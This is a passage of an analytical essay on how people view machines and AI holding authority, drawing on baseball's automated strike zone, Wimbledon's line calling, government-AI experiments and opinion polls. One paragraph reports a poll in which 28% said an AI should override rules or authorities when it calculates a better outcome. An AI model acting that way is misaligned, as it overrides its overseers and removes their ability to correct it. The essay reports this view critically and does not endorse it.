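Another possible reason is that full automation would have made some of the players' skills useless. Catchers practice framing, which means catching a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. Framing can't fool a camera, but it can still fool umpires, who make about 97% of the calls unchallenged. Appeals have also created a new skill. Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto won 81% of his appeals, far above the average for catchers, and Aaron Boone, the New York Yankees' manager, told the Associated Press that knowing when to appeal was "like a new muscle" for players.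 Wanting to keep such skills in the game is a preference about what makes baseball worth playing, so it is weak evidence of whether people think humans should hold authority.

Pace is a weaker explanation for why players prefer appeals to full automation. Appeals took 13.8 seconds each in spring training, so at the 2026 rate they add about a minute per game, while full automation needs no stoppages. The league did worry about too many stoppages, but that was a reason to limit appeals. Almost 40% of Triple-A games in early 2024 had more than six appeals, and 89% of fans wanted six or fewer. Full automation could, however, have slowed games by producing more walks.

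Players may also have disliked the machine's strike zone. Baseball America's *Triple-A Pitch Data Shows Robo Ump Strike Zone Didn’t Work As Hoped* (2024) compares games played under the two versions.

| | Full automation | Challenge system |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes as a share of pitches, 2023 | 60.57% | 62.40% |
| Batters who walked, 2023 | 12.30% | 10.45% |
| Earned runs allowed per nine innings, 2023 | 5.18 | 4.73 |
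| Strikes as a share of pitches, 2024 | 61.37% | 61.96% |
| Batters who walked, 2024 | 11.78% | 11.01% |
| Earned runs allowed per nine innings, 2024 | 5.21 | 4.86 |

Umpires were calling strikes on pitches just outside the rectangular strike zone, and the machine was not. Pitchers had learned to aim for those edges, so full automation changed how the game was played as well as who called the pitches. The league first set the machine's zone 19 inches wide, which produced a surge of strikeouts, then narrowed it to 17 inches and changed how it set the height. By 2024 the gap in walks was less than half its 2023 size, yet only 11% of personnel wanted full automation. This suggests that they had objections besides the zone, although some may have formed their opinion when the gap was larger.

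The zone also complicates the claim that the machine is more accurate. The rule book describes a zone with depth, but NBC Sports Bay Area reported in 2024 that there was little desire to have the computer enforce it and no consensus on an alternative. The zone used to depend partly on where the batter stood, and under ABS it does not. According to KTOP, Toronto manager John Schneider pointed out that a pitch can therefore catch the front or back corner of the plate even though it would have been a ball where it passed the batter. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* notes that before ABS each umpire decided the exact edge of the zone, and there was no agreed standard for checking calls. Some of the 10.9 "errors" per game were therefore strikes that players had long expected umpires to call.

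The strike zone changed even though baseball kept human umpires. Borderline strikes fell from 2.3% of all pitches in 2022 to 1.6% in 2025 and 1.5% early in 2026, according to FanSided (2026). Most of that fall came before players could appeal calls in the regular season. The league began grading umpires more strictly on close pitches in 2025, according to FanGraphs. Walks rose 7.3% in the first full month of 2026, Newsday (2026) reported, and pitcher Paul Sewald complained to Associated Press writer Brandt about a smaller zone. Brandt found no direct evidence that ABS had caused the increase. Still, humans can make nearly every decision while a machine's standard increasingly determines what they decide.

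To separate these motives, the league would have to offer players full automation with the strike zone umpires used to call. Players who still refused would be objecting to the machine, or to the loss of framing and appeals, rather than to a new zone.

### Tennis without line judges

Major tennis tournaments have gone further than baseball. From 2007 to 2024, Wimbledon players could challenge a line judge's in-or-out call, and a video review decided it. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic line calling, using more than 450 cameras across 18 courts. By then every event on the men's tour and many on the women's tour used automated calls, according to eNCA's *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions* (2025). The French Open was the only one of tennis's four biggest tournaments that still had line judges.

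The system received mixed reviews. Russian player Karen Khachanov said that without line judges the courts seemed too big and players felt lonely (RNZ, 2025). A more accurate camera would not address this complaint, because it is about the company of other people on the court.

The worst failure came on July 6, 2025, in a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. With the first set tied at four games each, Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed out, which would have won Pavlyuchenkova the game, but the system made no call. Because Wimbledon had also scrapped video review, the chair umpire ordered the players to replay the point, the Associated Press reported. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game and told him, "You took the game away from me", but she won the match.

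The club first blamed operator error for a single missed call. It then found that staff had mistakenly switched the system off on part of the court, and that the system had missed three calls in one game, according to the BBC's *'Human error'*. The Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported that the club apologized to both players but said it still had "full confidence in the accuracy of the ball-tracking technology". The club also told Sky Sports that it had changed the system, but another error followed within days.

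The club defended the accuracy of the cameras' ball tracking, which the incident did not test. Pavlyuchenkova's problem was that the machine was off and she had no right of appeal that could restore the point. In baseball, an umpire still calls every pitch and can carry on if the cameras fail. An accurate machine can still lead to poor decisions if nobody notices that it has stopped working, or if the people in charge can't correct its mistakes.

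Fully automated line calling has spread across most of professional tennis, which fits the idea that baseball players were defending their strike zone and their skills more than human authority. A line on a tennis court has a fixed position that everyone accepts, and no player makes a living by persuading a line judge that a ball was out, so automation took away neither a familiar standard nor a valued skill. But tournament organizers made the decision, so the spread of the machines doesn't prove that players wanted them. The reactions in news reports also come from a few players, who may not represent the rest or the public.

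### What sport can show about authority

The baseball case shows that people whose careers are at stake may reject a machine that would make fewer errors than a human umpire, yet welcome it as a check on that umpire. It doesn't show how much people value running their own lives, because a batter who prefers an umpire to a camera is choosing between two outside judges.

A wrong call also harms a player far less than a wrong decision on bail or surgery harms a defendant or a patient, and spectators may even enjoy arguing about it. The strike zone is a convention that the league can redraw between seasons to get more hits or fewer walks, so people can reasonably care about tradition and entertainment as well as accuracy. They have much less reason to accept errors for the sake of either when someone's liberty or health is at stake.

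The way the league introduced the machine may have mattered too. Minor league players tried both versions before the major leagues adopted one, the league asked players what they thought, and players held four of the 11 votes on the committee. People who face a machine in a court or a benefits office seldom get a trial period or a vote, so the approval of ABS in baseball may not carry over to those settings, even if the machine is just as accurate.

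## Public agencies that use AI: better service and a weaker sense of control

Unlike the baseball players, taxpayers and benefit claimants seldom have a say in how a machine will judge them. Wuttke and colleagues studied how people in Britain would feel about their government if AI did such work. They recruited 1,201 people from an online panel to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation, and dropped three who failed both attention checks. Each person read three scenarios in random order, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail.

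Every scenario came in five versions, assigned at random. In the first, people do the work, often slowly or unevenly. Officials check tax returns by hand, a standard welfare application takes four to six weeks, and judges' bail decisions vary with bias and fatigue. In the second, AI does the work and readers learn only of its benefits. It checks a tax return in seconds, often approves simple welfare claims within 24 hours, and scores every defendant by the same criteria. The other three versions repeat these benefits, and each adds a different warning. In one, the agency can no longer take the work back because its staff have lost the skills to do it. In another, citizens cannot effectively challenge the machine's decisions. In the last, nobody can understand the decisions because the manufacturer keeps the system's rules secret.

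After each scenario, participants rated four statements about "this country" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two measured trust that the government will always act in its citizens' best interests and that it will "make quick and good decisions". The other two measured loss of control: "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control".

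| Version | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, cannot be taken back | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, cannot be challenged | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, cannot be understood | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading only about the benefits raised trust by half a point and the sense of lost control by 0.36 points. Both changes are modest, at about a third and a quarter of a standard deviation, but neither is likely to be due to chance. People who read about human officials already felt a slight loss of control, scoring 4.14, just above the middle of the scale.

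### Why better results did not bring more control

The performance explanation alone does not predict this combination. The people who read only about benefits had little reason to doubt the results, and their higher trust suggests they believed what they read. If they cared only about results, they should have felt no worse about anything than the people who read about slow officials. But better service, such as a faster tax refund, does not give people more say over the agency that provides it.

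Some of the gain in trust came from how the study described the two services. One trust statement is about quick decisions, and the AI version describes quick decisions. The human version also emphasizes delays and mistakes, so participants compared good service by AI with poor service by people. The difference in speed less obviously explains the drop in control. Wuttke and colleagues predicted the rise in trust when they registered the study but made no prediction about control in this version, so that finding would be firmer if another team replicated it. The figures are averages, so the participants who gained trust may not be the ones who felt a loss of control.

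The balance between the two effects differed by type of decision. The figures below compare the benefits-only version with the human version.

| Decision | Change in trust | Change in felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Tax returns | +0.41 | +0.35 |
| Welfare applications | +0.67 | +0.23 |
| Bail | +0.38 | +0.43 |

The paper describes the drop in people's sense of control as robust in all three areas, but in welfare it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Trust rose most in welfare, perhaps because the AI cut the wait from weeks to days for people short of money. In bail, where a person's liberty is at stake, the drop in sense of control was at least as large as the gain in trust. The margins of error overlap, so this ordering could be due to chance.

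A pretest with 301 other people helps explain why participants' sense of control fell even without a warning. Compared with people who read about human officials, those who read only about the AI's benefits agreed more that the government could no longer function effectively without AI (by 0.81 points) and that it was difficult to scrutinize how the government reaches its decisions (by 0.36 points). Their belief that they could challenge an unfair decision was 0.23 points weaker, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants seem to have worked out some of the risks themselves, especially dependence. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that people may also find AI's impersonal nature alien, which would be a dislike of machines as such, but they did not test this.

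### What the warnings added

Each warning lowered trust by more than the benefits had raised it, although the benefits described were the same. Trust was about half a point lower than under human officials, and the sense of lost control was about 0.9 points higher than in the benefits-only version. When the agency could not take the work back, 81.6% of answers were on the "losing control" side of the scale, compared with 45.4% under human officials. In the welfare scenario, only the warning that nobody could understand the decisions reliably lowered trust below its level under human officials.

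Wuttke and colleagues use the term "failure by success" for the danger that governments adopt AI because it works, its use spreads, and the public later notices what it has lost. The experiment shows how people react when told about those losses, but not whether they would notice them on their own.

It also can't show which of the three concerns matters most. The warnings had similar effects, and in the pretest a warning about one concern also affected people's beliefs about the others. Reading that the system's rules were secret lowered people's belief that they could challenge a decision by 0.80 points, nearly as much as reading that challenges rarely succeed (0.90). This makes sense, because someone who isn't told why they were refused has little to argue against.

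The warnings described bad results as well as lost control. In the tax scenario, staff could not find the cause of systematic errors in the returns of self-employed people, most incorrect assessments stood, and critics suspected the secret system of favoring the wealthy. A person who cared only about accuracy and fairness would have good reason to object. The language was also strong, so a participant who read that the tax office is "at the mercy of the AI system" and then agreed that the country is losing control may have been repeating the scenario.

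Two further versions would have made the results easier to interpret. One would describe an AI with published rules, working appeals and enough trained officials to replace it. If people's sense of control recovered, the original worry was about safeguards. The other would describe human officials who give no reasons and whom nobody can overrule. If people felt as powerless under them as under the AI, the loss of control would have little to do with AI.

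### Working for an algorithm and reading about one

The participants in Britain only imagined dealing with AI. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv gave people direct experience of an algorithm's decisions. In 2023 they surveyed workers on an American online labor market about using algorithms instead of human officials for decisions such as parole, food stamps, visas and police patrols. Each worker then received a task that paid either $3 or $1, apparently assigned by an algorithm or a named member of staff. The assignment was actually random, and the work was identical.

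A different employer asked the policy questions again four to seven days after the task (weeks, according to the university's summary). Among the 1,502 workers who finished, those assigned by the algorithm supported AI in public policy about as much as those assigned by a person, whether or not they got the better-paid task. The workers assigned by the algorithm had noticed the difference, since they were less satisfied with the assignment and put in less effort.

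A single message about an eight-minute task is a mild version of what the university calls an "AI boss", and years of working under one might change more people's views. Workers may also see no connection between a job assignment and parole decisions. Some who lost the better-paid task objected that an algorithm could not know them, but others said much the same about the member of staff, which suggests that the algorithm was not the only problem.

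The task itself was a second experiment. One group of workers rated mostly favorable expert comments about AI, another rated mostly unfavorable ones, and the rest rated comments about fashion. Compared with the fashion group, workers who read favorable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who read unfavorable ones were 8 points less likely. People skeptical of AI also became more favorable after reading about its benefits. The average shifts were small. The comments were experts' opinions and predictions, though the university calls them "new, objective information".

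Workers most often chose a comment about AI's accuracy as the most persuasive one in its favor (26%), and a comment about racial discrimination as the most persuasive one against it (25.5%). This supports the performance explanation, since people changed their minds when they read about results. But views on parole barely changed, and workers had already been among the least willing to accept AI there. Margalit and Raviv did not ask workers whether they felt in control, so the workers could have become more supportive of AI and still felt less in charge, as the British participants did.

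### Self-government or fear of error and abuse

The two control statements that Wuttke and colleagues used are more directly about self-government than most questions in this field. The first is about what "we" control as a people rather than as customers, and the second is about the individual. Neither mentions mistakes, bias or mistreatment, so someone who agrees with them after reading only about a fast and consistent system is objecting to something other than bad decisions.

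But the statements measure whether people think they have control, not how much they value it. A participant can agree that anonymous forces make the decisions and not mind. One who does mind may want control for its own sake, or as protection against machine errors or misuse by officials. The phrase "anonymous forces" may also fit a computer better than a named judge, whatever the participant feels about either. Participants also had to imagine how their country worked, but the statements referred to "this country", so some may have answered about Britain as it is.

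Participants also said whether the government should use more AI, less AI or the same amount, which comes closer to measuring what people would accept. After reading about human officials, 45.4% wanted more. (The paper gives the same figure for the share who felt a lack of control, so one of the two may be an error.) After reading only about the AI's benefits, 23% wanted more. Wuttke and colleagues say this is because the described system had largely met the demand. Estimates for the three areas imply that the share who wanted less also rose, from about one in six to just over a quarter. Most people therefore seem to have accepted the loss of control in exchange for better service. After a warning, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less AI.

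People also give heavy weight to results in experiments that ask them to trade one feature against another. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* reports two earlier studies of algorithms in policing and health care, with more than 3,000 Germans. Participants would give up transparency, and public involvement in designing the algorithm, for small gains in effectiveness. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* reports that cost and accuracy seemed to matter more than human involvement when British respondents judged AI for processing permits. More human involvement still raised acceptance, but it did little to make up for flaws such as inaccuracy. This finding, like the one on the right to review in the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, counts against the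 idea that people want officials involved mainly to catch errors.

People may also value being heard. Wang and colleagues cite research by Lind and others in which people judged a procedure fairer when they could speak, even if they spoke too late to change the decision. *Balancing automation and discretion (2026)* describes a study in which 43 people used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity document and apply for social housing. Their ratings did not differ significantly with the level of human involvement, though a study this small could easily miss a difference. In interviews, they wanted human oversight to be meaningful rather than symbolic, with a conversation about their circumstances before the decision and help with appeals afterward. Their wish for a conversation may not be only about being heard, since it might also lead to a better decision.

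The wider public is also more confident about the services AI will bring than about how agencies will use it. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in the organization's member countries, which are mostly rich democracies. On average, 43% were confident that government agencies would use AI to tailor services better and 42% that it would cut costs. Fewer expected that humans would keep oversight and the final say in critical areas (37%), that AI would treat people fairly (35%) or that agencies would be open about its use (34%). The survey measured what people expect governments to do, not which outcomes they care about most.

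In the same survey, the belief most closely linked to optimism about government AI was that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. People who trusted the national government were also more optimistic, though this link was weaker. This suggests that people judge the institution using the AI as well as the AI itself. The result is consistent with a desire for self-government, because citizens who trust their government may feel that it still answers to them, but it is also consistent with a fear of abuse.

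One person can have both motives. The OECD recounts a scandal in the Netherlands in which a government AI system led to false fraud accusations against 26,000 families and disproportionately targeted people with dual nationality or a migrant background. A Dutch parent who now wants the power to question and stop such a system may see that power as a citizen's right, want to avoid another false accusation, or both.

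## Polls on letting AI govern

Some pollsters have asked whether an AI should do politicians' own work, beyond tasks such as checking tax returns under ministers whom voters can remove. Support ranges from under 4% in one survey to 65% of Spaniards in another, and much of the difference comes from how the pollsters asked the question.

IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries in January 2019. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that a quarter of them would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians. Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024), in *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, instead describe the question as whether people would let an AI "make important decisions about the running of the country". Someone could agree to that and still want politicians to make most decisions.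 In 2021 the university asked whether people wanted fewer members of their national parliament, with an AI taking the vacated seats. About half of Europeans said yes, from roughly 45% in Germany and the Netherlands to 65% in Spain. König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, cautions that some may have agreed because they wanted a smaller parliament. The change of question could explain most of the apparent doubling in support between the two polls.

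Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes an American poll that drew attention in December 2025. The company ran it with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, between October 31 and November 2, surveying 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), the question first told respondents that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of officials, agencies and politicians. It then asked whether, if AI continues to improve, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI control most public policy decisions. In response, 41% were in favor, 49% were against and 10% were not sure. The question included a reason to support the proposal but none to oppose it, and the condition about improvement let respondents imagine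 an AI far better than the ones they knew.

The Collective Intelligence Project gathers public opinion on AI for developers and governments. Its Global Dialogues are online surveys, each of about a thousand people from around 70 countries. They include a softer question, whether AI could make better decisions on participants' behalf than their government representatives. *How the World Lives with AI*, the project's report covering 2025, found that 37% agreed.

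In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked people in Britain and Japan how far they would support "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians", on a scale from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely) (*Democracy by algorithm?*, 2025).

| Poll | Who answered | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | 2,500 adults in seven European countries | Letting an AI make important decisions about running the country | About 25% in favor |
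| IE University, 2021 | Adults in several European countries | Fewer members of parliament, with their seats going to an AI | About half in favor |
| Pickering and colleagues, 2024 | 990 people in Britain | AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | Average 1.40 out of 5 |
| Pickering and colleagues, 2024 | 2,117 people in Japan | The same | Average 2.21 out of 5 |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2025 | About 1,000 people per round worldwide | Whether AI could decide better than their representatives | 37% agreed |
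| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | 1,496 US likely voters under 40 | Giving an AI control of most policy decisions | 41% in favor |
| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | 1,103 people in 69 countries | How they would most like community decisions handled | 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them |

Nearly four in five people in Britain gave the lowest possible answer. The American sample was younger, but age does not explain the contrast. In the British data, each extra year of age lowered support by about 0.01 points, so a typical 25-year-old would still have averaged about 1.65. The leading introduction, the differences between the two countries and the word "robots", which may have put some people off, probably matter more.

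Global Dialogues participants are probably more at ease with AI than the general public. The project recruits them through an online research platform, and they tend to live in cities and use digital tools a lot. In the ninth round, 67% were under 35.

### Where the 58 percent comes from

Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025, gives a much higher figure, with 58% agreeing that AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. That 58% almost certainly comes from a different question. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the fourth round, held in May 2025, 58% said they trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, 28% said the same of elected officials, and 38% thought AI could make better decisions.

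The project's other publications support this reading. Agnew, its research director, gives 37% for better decisions and 56.6% for trust in chatbots. Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives 38% for the sixth round and adds that the finding has held steady in every round, which a jump to 58% in one round would contradict. The figure for "could decide better" is therefore 37% or 38%. Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* overstates even this result, saying that "the global public" reports that AI could make better decisions, when more than six in ten did not agree.

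The project's claim that most people trust chatbots more than their representatives also doesn't follow from the 58%. Participants rated the two separately, and some who trusted their chatbot may have trusted their representatives just as much. If 58% trust their chatbot and 28% trust their representatives, the share who trust only their chatbot could be anywhere from 30% to 58%.

People who trust a chatbot are also trusting it as an adviser. Someone who asks it about a tenancy dispute can ignore its answer, but is not free to ignore a law.

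### AI as adviser and AI as ruler

Pickering and colleagues asked people to rate both AI taking decisions for politicians and "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions". The supporting role averaged 2.12 in Britain, against 1.40 for AI deciding, and 2.48 in Japan, against 2.21. Respondents in both countries preferred AI as an adviser, but neither group welcomed that role, and almost half of the British respondents did not support it at all.

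König covered a wider range of uses. He asked 1,115 people from an online panel representative of Germans aged 18 to 74 to rate six uses of AI, bearing in mind that the technology would probably become more advanced. In order of increasing authority, these were routine administrative tasks, complex administrative tasks, informing decisions in ministries, assisting members of parliament, making decisions in place of politicians, and standing for election. The more authority the AI had, the less people accepted it. Only routine administration scored above the middle of the scale, and about 10% gave the uses with the most authority a score of 3 or more out of 5. In *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) later found the same pattern within administration, with people in Britain and Japan fairly open to AI for routine work and less open as decisions called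 for more discretion.

Americans make a similar distinction for decisions about individuals. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, weighted to match the population. Fewer than one in ten would let an AI decide, without human oversight, who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. More would let it assist (34% for hiring and 26% for parole), but between 45% and 54% said AI should have no part in such decisions. These questions concern institutions that judge people rather than make laws, so they are only indirect evidence about political power.

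People may prefer AI as an adviser rather than a ruler for several reasons. Those who expect an AI to make mistakes will want somebody able to reject its advice. Those who think voters should choose whoever makes the law will also prefer an adviser, however good the AI is. The British answers offer some help in telling these explanations apart. Graduates were more favorable than others to AI advice for members of parliament, by 0.29 points, but less favorable to AI taking the decisions, by 0.16 points after the researchers controlled for general attitudes to AI. If graduates had simply had a lower opinion of AI's abilities, they should have been less favorable to both.

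People who were more confident in AI were also only slightly more willing to let it decide. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that AI has many beneficial applications. Each additional point went with 0.23 points more support for AI advice but only 0.08 more for AI decisions. At that rate, people in Britain who agreed as strongly as possible would still average about 1.6 out of 5 on letting AI decide. The performance explanation predicts more support than this among enthusiasts, though people can think AI is useful in general without thinking it would govern well.

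### Distrust of politicians

Many people interpret these polls as a sign of dissatisfaction with politicians. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute attributes young voters' responses to their view that institutions are broken and corrupt. Robert Wyllie, a political scientist, told The Washington Times (2025) that the poll reflects dissatisfaction with the people in government more than optimism about technology. If they are right, support for AI rule is a protest and should be strongest among people who trust their government least.

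In Britain and Japan, people who trusted their government less were, on average, no more supportive of AI decisions. Pickering and colleagues measured trust in government from 1 to 7. In Japan, each extra point of trust went with 0.05 points more support for AI decisions, so the most trusting people scored about 0.3 points above the least trusting. In Britain the link was close to zero. In both countries, people with more trust were also more supportive of AI advice. These averages could hide a group of angry people who want AI to replace politicians, outnumbered by people who distrust anything their government might install.

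A larger study by Sidhu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It combined a 2019 survey in Canada with a spring 2020 survey in 15 European OECD countries, for 16,911 complete responses. Respondents read examples of an algorithm replacing a human, such as in choosing whose taxes to audit or which small business gets a government loan. They then said whether each of eight reasons for governments to do this was acceptable. If contempt for politicians made people want machines instead, people with populist views should have accepted more of the reasons, but populism made no difference overall. People hostile to elites were less likely to accept the reasons about fairness, one of which was to keep officials' biases out of decisions. The study did not measure trust in government, so it tests the effect of hostility to elites rather than of distrust in general.

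Partisan patterns also fit the protest theory poorly. In the American poll, taken while a Republican was president, 55% of conservatives, 45% of moderates and 28% of liberals favored giving an AI control of policy. Kendal attributes this to conservatives being more cynical about institutions, but the published questions did not measure cynicism. People on the right were also more favorable to AI making decisions in Britain, but political leaning made no reliable difference in Japan.

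The Rutgers researchers found a reversal that suggests another explanation. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president in between, so people may judge AI partly by who can direct it. The parties' positions on AI could also have changed their supporters' minds. Either way, confidence rose among supporters of the party in power, the opposite of what we would expect from a protest.

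### What people think democracy is for

König tested the rival idea that support for AI depends on what people want democracy to be. He started from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's argument that an AI finds the best way to reach a goal somebody has already set, while much of politics is arguing over what the goals should be. People who see politics as a search for the right solution can welcome a better problem-solver, but those who think that people will always disagree, and must be able to reopen any decision, have a reason to object however much the AI improves.

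To measure this, König asked people how far they agreed with five conceptions of democracy. The liberal one emphasizes a plurality of views and the continuing right to contest decisions. In the technocratic one, experts find the best policy. In the populist one, politics carries out the people's single true will. The other two require less of citizens. In one, professional politicians govern undisturbed. In the other, government delivers whatever people want at the moment and treats all views as equally valid.

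People's ideas about democracy made almost no difference to their support for AI in public administration or AI that assists politicians, but they mattered for AI that would replace politicians. The link was strongest for the liberal view of democracy. The more people valued disagreement and the right to contest decisions, the less they supported replacing politicians with AI. People who wanted a populist democracy also seemed to oppose it. Support was higher among people who would accept any arrangement that satisfies what people want.

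People who wanted rule by experts were no more favorable to letting AI govern than others were, which König had not expected. They care about good results from qualified decision-makers, so they should have been the first to consider a machine. Perhaps they doubted that an AI was a real expert. They may also value human experts for more than their results, such as their ability to give reasons and answer questions.

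These are correlations from one country. All the attitudes König measured, including general opinions of AI, accounted for 41% of the variation in support for AI in administration but only 16% for AI replacing politicians, which nearly everyone rejected whatever they thought about democracy. Still, the idea that people want to govern themselves fits these results better than the idea of a protest fits the results about distrust, because the people most opposed to AI rule were those who most valued being able to argue with their rulers.

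Support is much higher when polls offer good results and don't propose changing elections. In the 16 countries, 55.6% of people accepted at least five of the eight reasons for governments to use algorithms, and 19% accepted all eight. Cutting fraud was acceptable to 64%, and saving time to 47%. Acceptance ranged from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy, though country made little difference after allowing for age, education, sex and income. The question format encourages agreement, because a person can find fraud prevention an acceptable reason and still not want the algorithm. Sidhu and colleagues counted "not sure" as a refusal, which works in the opposite direction.

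Age has opposite effects on answers to the two kinds of question. The oldest respondents in the 16 countries accepted about 1.2 more reasons than the youngest, but in Britain and Japan older people were less willing to let AI decide for politicians. These attitudes are compatible, because a person can want a faster and more honest tax office and still want to elect the people who set the taxes.

### Keeping humans in control

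In the sixth Global Dialogue, in August 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,032 people how AI should behave when handling money, suggesting medical actions or organizing family logistics. About eight in ten preferred a system that asks permission before it acts, even if that makes it slower. They may not value control for its own sake, because a request for permission also gives them a chance to catch mistakes. Among people who used AI daily for work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made an error.

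That motive is less likely to explain the answers to another question, reported in the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025. In that poll, 28% of participants thought an AI should set aside existing rules, or overrule the authorities, when it calculates that doing so would turn out better. The question specifies a better outcome, but only by the AI's own calculation, which a cautious person might not accept. The figure also needs some caution because it comes from the review that mislabeled the 58%.

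The young American voters were more permissive. Asked about giving an advanced AI authority over the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war, 35% were in favor and 56% against. After hearing that many Americans are dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court, 36% would let an AI determine the rights of individuals and families, including rights to speech, religion and property. As with the question on policy, Rasmussen Reports mentioned a benefit or a grievance but no danger in each question, so the opposition is more striking than the support.

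When the Rutgers survey asked Americans of all ages to choose between strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation. This is a preference about how government should treat AI companies. People could want strict regulation because they fear job losses or fraud, without having thought about who should govern.

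### Thinking AI could decide better and wanting it to decide

In the Collective Intelligence Project's ninth Global Dialogue, 36.6% of respondents thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But only 3.7% picked an AI that decides for them as their favorite way of settling community matters. Even if all of them also thought AI could decide better, about nine in ten of the people who thought so preferred some other arrangement.

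The two questions differ in more than the verb. The first compares AI with representatives, and many people have a low opinion of representatives. The second offers more attractive options, and almost half of participants (49.7%) chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. The decisions also differ, because residents could settle a community matter such as a new park themselves, but not a national budget.

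Only 8.4% chose to have a human decide on their behalf, so people rejected a human decider nearly as firmly as an AI one. They wanted to decide for themselves with help, and they often preferred that help to come from AI. On spending local taxes, for instance, 47.8% preferred AI assistance and 28.0% human assistance. This pattern is consistent with valuing self-determination, and it makes fear of the technology an unlikely reason for refusing to let AI decide.

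The survey also asked participants to assume that AI makes each decision on a list more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. In the surgery and drone experiments, by contrast, about two-thirds or more chose the machine once it was clearly better. In those experiments, a worse decision meant that a patient or civilians died. It is much harder to picture what a more accurate law would be, or who has suffered from a less accurate one, and some participants may have answered "never" because they did not believe AI would be more accurate.

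Their explanations suggest that many had a principle in mind. One of the most widely shared explanations was that "we humans are the ones affected, we are the ones who make the decision", unlike an AI, which the decision does not affect. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with it. This is an objection about who has the right to decide, and it would apply to a perfect machine as well as to a foreign government or an unelected expert.

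It is less clear how much people would give up for that right. Nearly half of participants (48.7%) said that a main reason they stay out of community decisions is that they believe their view would change nothing. A third (33.0%) would rather have an AI quickly apply existing rules than have a longer meeting in person, so some of them would not give up even an evening for that right. People give up nothing by answering "never" in a survey. A poll could test the principle with a specific trade-off, for example by asking how much higher their income would have to be before they would live under a competent AI that nobody could vote out.

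## What the pooled studies show

Each study so far covers only a few decisions and one set of participants, and some of their results conflict. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. It first converts each result into an effect size, which measures the size of a difference in units that do not depend on the scale each study used.

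A common effect size for preferences between machines and humans is Cohen's d:

d = (average rating of the machine − average rating of the human) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much ratings vary between participants. The value of d is positive when participants favored the machine and negative when they favored the human.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found an average effect size (d) of −0.15 across 287 results from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants, a small preference for humans. If one randomly chosen person rated the machine and another rated the human, the machine would get the higher rating about 46% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found an average of −0.21 across 440 results. Li and colleagues' results ranged from −2.04 to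 1.53, so the average is a poor guide to any particular decision.

### Capability and personal treatment

Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues tried to explain why some studies find aversion to AI and others appreciation. Their review in *Psychological Bulletin*, *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think it more capable than humans at the task and see no need to consider an individual's particular circumstances. The average effect was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere, with positive values meaning a preference for AI.

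Every study in the review compared preferences for AI and for humans in a specific setting. The articles listed in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* include the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the advice experiments by Logg and colleagues, Bigman and Gray's moral scenarios and the medical experiments by Longoni and colleagues, so the review is not independent of that evidence. The newest articles date from 2022, so few if any participants had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

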